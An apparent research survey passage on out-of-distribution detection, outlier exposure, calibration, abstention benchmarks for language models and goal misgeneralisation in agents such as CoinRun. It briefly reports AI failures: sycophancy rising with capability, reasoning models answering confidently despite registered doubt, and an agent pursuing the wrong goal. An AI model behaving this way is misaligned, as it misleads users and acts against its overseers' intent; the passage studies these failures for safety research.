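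Neither the caption nor the discussion names the methods, the networks, the detector or the unknown images. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the improvement would hold for other networks or other unknown images. The plot is therefore weak evidence, although the claim is fairly modest and would be true if even one method reliably beat the trend. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention a similar plot in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), a paper on out-of-distribution generalisation.

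### Two directions of influence

The correlation between accuracy and AUROC is evidence about whether more capable classifiers are better detectors, but it doesn't show whether research on detection makes classifiers more capable.

Hendrycks and Mazeika give examples of capability and safety influencing each other. Pretraining makes models more accurate and also improves several measures of safety. Some researchers train language models on human preferences to make them safer, but people prefer smarter models, so this training can also raise capability.

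The AUROC of Relative Mahalanobis rose with classifier accuracy across the networks trained only on ImageNet. But Relative Mahalanobis is a post-hoc detector that can't change the classifier's labels, so using it doesn't make the classifier more accurate.

Outlier exposure is meant to improve detection, but in one experiment it mainly improved classification. Wang and colleagues used it on the open-set version of TinyImageNet, with a large collection of web photographs as the training outliers. Accuracy rose from 83.4% to 87.3%, while AUROC with MLS rose only from 81.3% to 81.4%.

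Measuring one network's accuracy can miss other externalities, because an idea from detection research might later help people build better classifiers. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that outlier exposure, by improving anomaly detection, could improve active learning, in which a model picks the examples that people should label next. They think this matters little because active learning based on uncertainty isn't very powerful at present. They conclude that outlier exposure improves the balance, but give no accuracy or AUROC figures for it. They are also two of the method's three inventors, so measurements by other groups are more informative.

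### Measuring the distance from the line

To turn the idea of differential progress into a test, we can fit a line to the results of ordinary networks:

$$\hat{D} = \alpha + \beta A$$

Here $A$ is accuracy and $\hat{D}$ is the AUROC that the line predicts. If a network's actual AUROC is $D$, its distance from the line is $D - \hat{D}$.

The numbers in this example are invented. The first five networks are ordinary, and the line through them is $\hat{D} = 33 + 0.6A$.

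| Network | Accuracy | AUROC | Predicted AUROC | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 69 | 69 | 0 |
| 2 | 65 | 73 | 72 | +1 |
| 3 | 70 | 74 | 75 | −1 |
| 4 | 75 | 77 | 78 | −1 |
| 5 | 80 | 82 | 81 | +1 |
| 3, trained for longer | 75 | 78 | 78 | 0 |
| 3, with a special method | 69 | 79 | 74.4 | +4.6 |

Longer training and the special method raise the AUROC of network 3 by similar amounts, 4 and 5 points. But longer training only brings the network up to the line, while the special method takes it well above.

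Network 3 started a point below the line, so the fairest measure of each method is how much it changes the distance:

$$\Delta D - \beta\,\Delta A$$

This is 1 point for longer training (4 − 0.6 × 5) and 5.6 points for the special method (5 + 0.6 × 1).

Ordinary networks also fall above and below the line, so a small distance from it may be due to chance. If these five networks were a random sample with normally distributed scatter, about 95% of new ordinary networks with 69% accuracy would fall within 4.0 points of the prediction. The special method is 4.6 points from the prediction, just outside that range.

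The method should also work on a stronger network. Suppose it gives network 5 an accuracy of 79% and an AUROC of 83%. The gain is then 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6 points instead of 5.6, so most of the original benefit came from compensating for a weak classifier. The method should also work on unknown images unlike any the developers used for training or tuning.

The hardest choice is which networks count as ordinary. In the Oxford experiments on TinyImageNet, AUROC rose by about half a point for each point of accuracy. Across the 56 ImageNet recipes, accuracy predicted almost none of the variation in AUROC, so a line fitted to those networks would be a poor guide to what happens "by default". It is therefore worth checking whether a result holds across a range of slopes. The relationship also can't stay linear near the maximum, since AUROC can't exceed 100%.

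### Outlier exposure on small images

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, adds a second term to the training loss:

$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{1/n}{p_i(x')}$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for a known image $x$ with label $y$. The second is a penalty for the outlier image $x'$, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. The penalty is zero when the network gives all $n$ known classes the same probability. Suppose a teapot is among the training outliers and the network gives it a probability of 4.7% for "cat", 93.6% for "dog" and 1.7% for "horse". The penalty before weighting is 1.30, and training reduces it by pushing all three probabilities towards a third.

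Outlier exposure changes a network's internal activations as well as its final probabilities. Wang and colleagues recorded the strongest activation in each of the four blocks of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 classes. With outlier exposure, the early blocks responded similarly to known and unknown images, but the later blocks separated them better than the same blocks in an ordinary network.

The table compares outlier exposure with ordinary training in their experiments, both scored with MLS. The training outliers were either 300,000 random images or the web photographs mentioned above. The last column is only a rough estimate because it uses the Oxford slope of 0.5, which comes from a different network.

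| Known classes and test | Training outliers | Accuracy | AUROC | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, six outside datasets | random images | −1.3 | +4.2 | +4.8 |
| Same test, DenseNet-121 | random images | −0.6 | +4.6 | +4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, six outside datasets | web photographs | 0.0 | +3.2 | +3.2 |
| Average of three CIFAR open-set tests | random images | +1.2 | +4.8 | +4.2 |
| Average of three CIFAR open-set tests | web photographs | +0.7 | −2.3 | −2.6 |
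| TinyImageNet open-set test | random images | 0.0 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| TinyImageNet open-set test | web photographs | +3.9 | +0.1 | −1.8 |

The first four rows are clear cases of differential progress because their gains stay above 3 points for any slope between 0 and 1. In the third row, the slope hardly matters because accuracy is almost identical for ordinary training (95.45%) and outlier exposure (95.47%).

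The web photographs improved detection on the outside datasets but worsened it on the CIFAR open-set tests, where the unknown images look much more like the known ones. Neither collection gave a real gain on TinyImageNet.

### When the test outliers look different

Average detection scores can hide large differences between test sets. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, outlier exposure lowered accuracy by 1.5 points and left average AUROC almost unchanged, at 79.6%, compared with 79.8% without it. But outlier exposure raised AUROC by 9.1 points on both house numbers and textures, and lowered it by 5.2 to 8.4 points on three sets of scene photographs.

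On the same test, the specialised method ARPL+CS gave accuracy 0.2 points higher than ordinary training and average AUROC 2.7 points higher. The AUROC results were mixed, rising about 8 points on each of two scene sets but falling 3.9 points on house numbers.

Wang and colleagues tested their explanation that outlier exposure depends on how closely the training outliers resemble the test outliers. One of their measures of resemblance is the average distance, in feature space, from each test outlier to its nearest training outliers:

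$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d(z_i, a_{ik})$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature vector of test outlier $i$, and $a_{ik}$ is that of its $k$-th nearest training outlier. $N$ is the number of test outliers, and $K$ is the number of neighbours counted for each. Detection got worse as this distance grew, on both small and large datasets, and a second measure that compares the whole set of test outliers with the whole set of training outliers showed the same pattern. This supports their explanation, although test sets that are far from the training outliers may also be hard for other reasons.

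Hendrycks and Mazeika are more optimistic, describing the benefit as robust across detectors, datasets and domains, and as extending to unseen types of anomaly. On CIFAR-10 it did extend to several datasets that differ a lot from each other, but the results on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are hard to reconcile with such a broad claim.

The moth experiments are better evidence for transfer, because adding species improved detection even though the extra training data excluded every genus found only among the unknown species. Extra moths are probably more useful than random photographs for recognising unfamiliar moths, which fits the idea that training outliers should resemble the likely unknowns.

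### Outlier exposure at larger scale

Wang and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s with outlier exposure for the Semantic Shift Benchmark. The table shows AUROC with MLS on the easy and hard unknowns.

| Test | Ordinary training | Scene photographs as outliers | Web photographs as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.3 / 75.1 | 82.4 / 75.6 | 79.4 / 72.6 |
| Birds | 88.3 / 79.3 | 79.2 / 73.8 | 75.2 / 70.3 |
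| Cars | 94.0 / 82.2 | 91.0 / 78.7 | 84.0 / 71.3 |
| Aircraft | 90.7 / 82.6 | 88.4 / 79.2 | 74.2 / 66.6 |

(The individual results for outlier exposure average 81.0% with scenes and 74.2% with web photographs, slightly higher than the 80.8% and 71.1% that the paper prints. Ordinary training, at 84.1%, is ahead either way.)

Wang and colleagues conclude that outlier exposure struggles at scale. But using scene photographs as the outliers slightly improved detection on ImageNet, the largest of their four datasets. Detection got worse on the bird, car and aircraft datasets, where unknown images show other varieties of the same thing. Learning to be unconfident about landscapes may not help a network notice an unfamiliar warbler, so the kind of unknown class may matter more than the size of the dataset. The tables don't give the accuracy of these outlier-exposure networks, so we can't calculate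 how far they are from a line relating detection to accuracy.

The "inverse correlation" between accuracy and detection that Wang and colleagues report for large datasets also comes from this experiment. The plot legend in their journal version lists four training methods: ordinary training, ARPL, and outlier exposure with each of the two outlier collections. With four averaged points, a correlation is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if it is above 0.95 or below −0.95. Even the positive relationship they report for small datasets looks weak. Using only the MLS results on CIFAR-10, the Pearson correlation between accuracy and detection across the four methods is 0.25.

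Half of the points come from outlier exposure, so the slope also depends heavily on which outliers the researchers chose. The result is therefore not good evidence that accurate ordinary classifiers are worse detectors. The line would also be unsuitable for measuring differential progress, because it was fitted partly to the methods we want to judge.

Wang and colleagues propose a combined measure, outlier-aware accuracy, for images with a covariate shift. It counts a result as correct if the system accepts an image and labels it correctly, or rejects an image that the classifier would have mislabelled. Averaged over all thresholds, ordinary training scored 0.658 with MLS, and outlier exposure with web photographs scored 0.611. The measure is useful for choosing a system to deploy, but because it combines detection and classification in a single number, it can't show which of them improved.

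### PixMix and detectors based on features

PixMix, the 2022 method that blends photographs with patterned images, didn't produce differential progress in the comparison of 56 ImageNet recipes:

| Training | Accuracy | Average AUROC | Change in distance from the standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2 | 89.1 | |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.4 | 88.1 | −1.6 |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 78.2 | 87.3 | −2.8 |

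The last column again assumes a slope of 0.5, but with a slope of zero the changes would still be −1.0 and −1.8. It may be fairer to compare PixMix with the seven other recipes that reached about the same accuracy as its shorter run, but PixMix ranked only fifth of the eight. These results are averages over 21 detectors, so PixMix might still help a particular detector. It might also work better on smaller images.

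Detectors based on feature statistics are better candidates because they leave accuracy unchanged, so any gain over the baseline on the same network is also a gain relative to the line. GRAM, which is nearly insensitive to classification errors, ranked well across the 56 recipes. But it did poorly on two of the three architectures in the label-noise study, so its advantage isn't general.

Relative Mahalanobis has a stronger record. It beat MSP on every network tested with NINCO, so it passes the test for photographs of new objects. It often failed on simple artificial images, however, so it does not pass for every kind of unknown input.

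### Stronger classifiers

A sceptic could argue that special methods mostly make up for weak classifiers, so their gains should vanish as classifiers improve. For example, in the Oxford experiments, the published lead of ARPL+CS over the plain classifier disappeared once Vaze and colleagues retrained both and scored the plain one with MLS.

Wang and colleagues similarly suspect that ReAct, which caps unusually high activations, has little to improve when the classifier is already strong. On a CIFAR-10 network with 95.5% accuracy, adding ReAct to MLS lowered average AUROC from 94.4% to 93.3%. Consistent with their suggestion, ReAct raised AUROC from 79.8% to 82.0% in their CIFAR-100 experiment, where accuracy was 78.7%. But the two networks also had different known classes, and ReAct is sensitive to its threshold, whose best value varied between test sets. Testing ReAct on weak and strong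 versions of one network would better isolate the effect of accuracy.

The 56 ImageNet recipes come closer to such a test, and ReAct did very badly there on the most accurate network. But mixup and similar techniques were the likely cause, so a network that reached the same accuracy another way might still benefit from ReAct.

ReAct can also undo the benefit of outlier exposure. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with random images as outliers, adding ReAct to MLS cut average AUROC from 98.6% to 86.9%. Researchers therefore can't assume that two methods that each improve detection will improve it more when combined.

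The CIFAR-10 results don't settle the objection for outlier exposure, because the ResNet-18 and the DenseNet-121, which gained similar amounts, were almost equally accurate to begin with. Fort and colleagues improved a much stronger pretrained transformer by training it on a few labelled outliers, but those outliers came from the classes it had to detect, so the experiment doesn't show that a strong network benefits from training on other outliers.

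The objection does not seem to hold for relative Mahalanobis. On NINCO, its lead over MSP was 3.5 points with a ResNet-50 and 6.8 points with a more accurate pretrained vision transformer. Unknown classes in the pretraining data may have inflated the transformer's result, but they can't explain the whole advantage, because relative Mahalanobis also beat MSP on all 12 networks trained only on ImageNet.

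## The same question in language models and agents

An image classifier has a fixed list of known classes, so a researcher can confirm that a teapot is unknown by checking the list. A language model takes questions on almost any subject and has no such list. Developers also seldom publish its training data, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a question is unlike anything in it. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* suggests uncertainty as a useful proxy when nobody can measure distribution shift directly.

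The two existing measures closest to OOD detection are calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, and abstention, whether a model declines to answer when no definite answer is warranted. Neither is the same as OOD detection. For example, "What will next week's lottery numbers be?" is a familiar kind of question that nobody can answer, while a question about a newly discovered moth may be unlike anything in the training data but easy to answer if the user pastes in an article about it.

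### One score for general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely many safety benchmarks track general capability. The title is the team's word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. The study uses data from dozens of models to apply the idea of differential progress developed by Hendrycks and Mazeika, who are both on the team.

Language models have no single equivalent of ImageNet accuracy, so the researchers built a capability score from 12 standard benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning:

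1. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. They found the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models, with the squares of the weights adding up to one. This is the first principal component, and its value for a model is that model's capability score.
4. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark.

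With two positively correlated benchmarks, both weights would be 0.71. A model 1 standard deviation above average on one and 0.6 above on the other would score 0.71 × 1.6, or about 1.1. In the real data, the capability score accounted for 71% of the variation among 26 chat models, so treating capability as a single quantity is a reasonable simplification.

About half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of 0.812 with capability, while the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. Some safety properties got worse as capability rose. Resistance to sycophancy, the habit of repeating the user's own opinion, had a correlation of −0.668 with capability.

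These results don't include OOD detection because Ren and colleagues left out anomaly detection and other areas that they thought lacked well-established benchmarks. Their vision experiments, which use ImageNet accuracy as the capability score, cover only adversarial robustness and calibration. The study therefore provides no direct evidence on whether OOD detection improves independently of capability.

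They do mention that OOD researchers commonly hold the model constant when they compare detectors, so that a more accurate classifier isn't mistaken for a better detector. They doubt that such norms last once a benchmark becomes popular. In research on corrupted images, for example, early measures controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them. The undertrained TinyImageNet baseline that papers kept quoting supports their doubt.

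### Calibration with and without accuracy

For calibration, Ren and colleagues used accuracy directly instead of the capability score. They tested the chat models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and 44 image classifiers on ImageNet. Whether calibration tracked accuracy depended almost entirely on how they measured it:

| Measure of calibration | Correlation with accuracy, language | Correlation with accuracy, vision |
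|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| Root-mean-square calibration error | 20.1% | 15.2% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and the actual outcomes. Root-mean-square calibration error compares each level of confidence with how often the model is right at that level. Lower is better for both, so the researchers flipped the signs to make a positive correlation mean that more accurate models score better.

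The Brier score has two parts. If $C$ is the model's confidence in its answer and $p_C$ is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, then

$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\left[(p_C - C)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[p_C(1-p_C)\right]$$

The first part is the square of the root-mean-square calibration error. The second, called refinement, is small when the model is nearly always right. (This formula is exact for a Brier score that counts only the chosen answer. Ren and colleagues define theirs over all the possible answers, so the formula explains the pattern without reproducing their exact scores.)

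Three invented models show how the parts can move separately:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration part | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | always 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 90% | always 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| C | 70% | 90% on half the questions, 50% on the rest | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated and Model B is overconfident, but B has the better Brier score because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend the root-mean-square error for comparing models. They accept that the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy is less likely to vary.

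The low correlations are less precise than the high ones. If the 26 chat models were a random sample, an observed correlation of 20.1% would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −20% to 55%, so accuracy and calibration could still be moderately linked.

The low correlations also may not apply to OOD detection, because the root-mean-square error leaves out refinement, which is affected by how well a model's confidence ranks its answers. Model C is right on 90% of the questions where it is 90% confident and on half of the others. It has the same accuracy and perfect calibration as A, but its confidence helps to tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 73.8%. A and B give every answer the same confidence, so their AUROC is 50%. OOD detectors also depend on ranking, so refinement is arguably more relevant to them than calibration.

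Plaut and two colleagues found evidence that ranking improves with capability. They gave 15 language models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and used MSP, here the highest probability among the answer letters, as the confidence score. Chat models were poorly calibrated at every level of capability, but their MSP still predicted which answers were right, and its predictions were better in more capable models. The same was true of base models, which haven't had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot.

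The correlation between accuracy and useful confidence scores holds for language models as well as image classifiers, at least for detecting wrong answers. It may or may not hold for detecting unfamiliar questions, which is a separate task, just as an image classifier's errors on familiar classes are a separate problem from images of unfamiliar ones.

### Questions that have no good answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested abstention with 20 datasets covering six kinds of question. The examples here are invented.

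| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Is there life elsewhere in our galaxy? |
| False premise | Why do penguins fly south for the winter? |
| Stale | Who is the current world chess champion? |
| Subjective | Which season is the best? |
| Underspecified context | a word problem with a necessary number missing |
| Underspecified intent | When did they win the cup? |

They made some of the underspecified questions by deleting everything before the final question in existing mathematics and science problems. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama. The main measure was recall, which is how often the model abstained when a question called for it. Saying "I don't know" counted as abstaining, and so did pointing out the false premise or missing fact.

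Average recall was almost the same for Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Its link with accuracy was positive on some datasets and negative on others. Models that gave more correct answers abstained more on incomplete school mathematics problems, but less on questions whose answers had changed since training, possibly because a model that has stored more facts is more likely to have an outdated answer.

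Reasoning training, which rewards models for working through problems to a correct answer, made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from and found that abstention recall was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It was also lower on mathematics and science questions, which the training had targeted. Letting one of the models reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its recall stayed flat on one dataset and fell on another. Results for o1 were mixed.

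Another language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. The researchers checked it on answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model, so it may have been less accurate on reasoning models' answers, which matter most for this comparison.

### Unable to tell, or unwilling to say

Recall can fall because the model has become worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, or because it now answers more questions of both kinds. The second is like lowering a detector's threshold, which accepts more teapots without changing the AUROC.

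Some of the evidence suggests that models can register uncertainty and still fail to abstain. The reasoning models often expressed doubt partway through, then gave a definite answer anyway. In one *AbstentionBench* test, a system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it. However, counting doubts in the reasoning as abstentions lowered precision, particularly for a model trained to second-guess itself. Kirichenko and colleagues also doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty.

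To separate the two causes, researchers also need the abstention rate on answerable questions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) distinguishes under-abstention, where a model confidently answers unanswerable questions, from over-abstention, where it withholds correct answers.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports both rates for eight current models. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. This is close to an open-set test because the options act as the known classes and the right label is missing.

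All eight models abstained more often when the correct answer was missing, but only by 1.5 to 11.1 points. The average rise was 5.05 points, and only the rises for OpenAI's Astra (11.1) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8) were statistically significant. The models differed much more in how often they abstained when the correct answer was present, from 0% to 63%. Astra abstained 74.1% of the time when the correct answer was missing, so recall alone would make it look like a good detector, but it also abstained 63.0% of the time when the correct answer was present.

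If we treat abstention as a yes-or-no score and count ties as half, these figures give an AUROC of 50% plus half the rise, which is 55.6% for Astra and 52.5% for the average model. The decisions to abstain therefore depended only slightly on whether a right answer existed. A graded confidence score might separate the questions better, and a model that finds Arctic science difficult may have good reason to abstain even when the right option is available.

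Newer models show the same effects of scale and reasoning. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models that plan actions for robots decline instructions when they should. Across the GPT 5.4 family, size made little difference and more reasoning effort reduced abstention. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained 39.0% of the time, while a model built for robotics abstained only 16.5% of the time.

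Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the rewards used in training favour confident, definite answers. If so, different rewards should improve abstention. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) takes this approach by training a model to give "I don't know" as its final answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that reasoning training doesn't have to make abstention worse.

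### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

An agent chooses a series of actions instead of a single label, so it can fail in ways that a classifier can't. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as a failure of OOD generalisation. An agent that could detect the unfamiliar setting might ask for help before doing harm.

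The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin. During training, the coin is always next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level, so nothing in training shows whether the goal is the coin or the wall. The agent learns to collect the coin about 95% of the time. When researchers move the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumps over walls and avoids enemies, but it runs past the coin to the right-hand wall.

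Czempin, Plaut and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an agent could use OOD detectors to decide when to ask for help. Once it asked, a mentor that knew the real goal took over for the rest of the level. For each method, they plotted the average reward against how often the agent asked. The baseline was to decide at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask.

According to Plaut, two simple rules did best. Under MaxProb, which is MSP applied to the agent's choice of action, the agent asks for help when its highest action probability is low. Under Heuristic, it asks with a fixed probability at every time step, whatever is on the screen. More elaborate detectors did no better than the random baseline, including an ensemble of networks and SVDD, which learns a boundary around familiar data and flags anything outside it.

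The Heuristic rule works because an agent that has missed the coin tends to stay in the level longer. If the agent has a 1% chance of asking at each step, it will ask in about 39% of levels that would otherwise last 50 steps, but in over 99% of those that would last 500. The rule therefore responds to a lack of progress and doesn't detect novelty. Plaut points out that this is good enough only because running to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If the wrong goal were dangerous, the agent might reach it before asking.

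Simple baselines are therefore strong here, as they are for image classifiers, but the elaborate detectors failed for reasons that may be specific to this kind of shift. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object changing place is a subtler shift than OOD researchers usually study. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), an earlier paper from the same project, offers another explanation: the agent's internal state didn't seem to represent the coin at all, and with methods based on that state, the agent asked for help only after making mistakes. The small classifier whose features for dogs and cats overlapped had a similar problem.

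Greater capability may not help here either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring those results with a faulty model of the reward. Better predictions would make the agent more competent at pursuing the wrong goal, whereas a more accurate classifier is at least better at its intended task.

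CoinRun is only one game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert across 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks, and found that no method was always best. The methods fell well short of an "oracle" that had trained with the expert in the test environments. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since a real agent can't practise on situations that its developers didn't foresee. Danesh and colleagues also attribute the gap to the methods' reliance on a simple class of decision rules.

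A detector can monitor an agent over time, which provides evidence that a single photograph can't. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a system with two detectors for different kinds of failure. One checks whether a robot's planned actions stay consistent from moment to moment, so it can catch erratic behaviour quickly. The other monitors the robot for longer to check whether it is making progress, much as Heuristic does indirectly.

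Plaut and colleagues have also proved that an agent can perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreparable. The proof assumes that the agent can calculate exactly how similar a new situation is to its past experience. Plaut calls this assumption unrealistic, and practical detectors can fall far short of it, as they did in CoinRun.

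For agents built on language models, his team tried a method that needs no separate detector. The team told 12 models that they could quit a task, and that they must quit in certain situations, such as when they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. Across 144 simulated tasks, average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The models didn't change, so greater capability can't explain the gain. But the experiment had no comparison prompt that asked for safe behaviour without mentioning quitting, so the reminder about safety may have produced some of the improvement.
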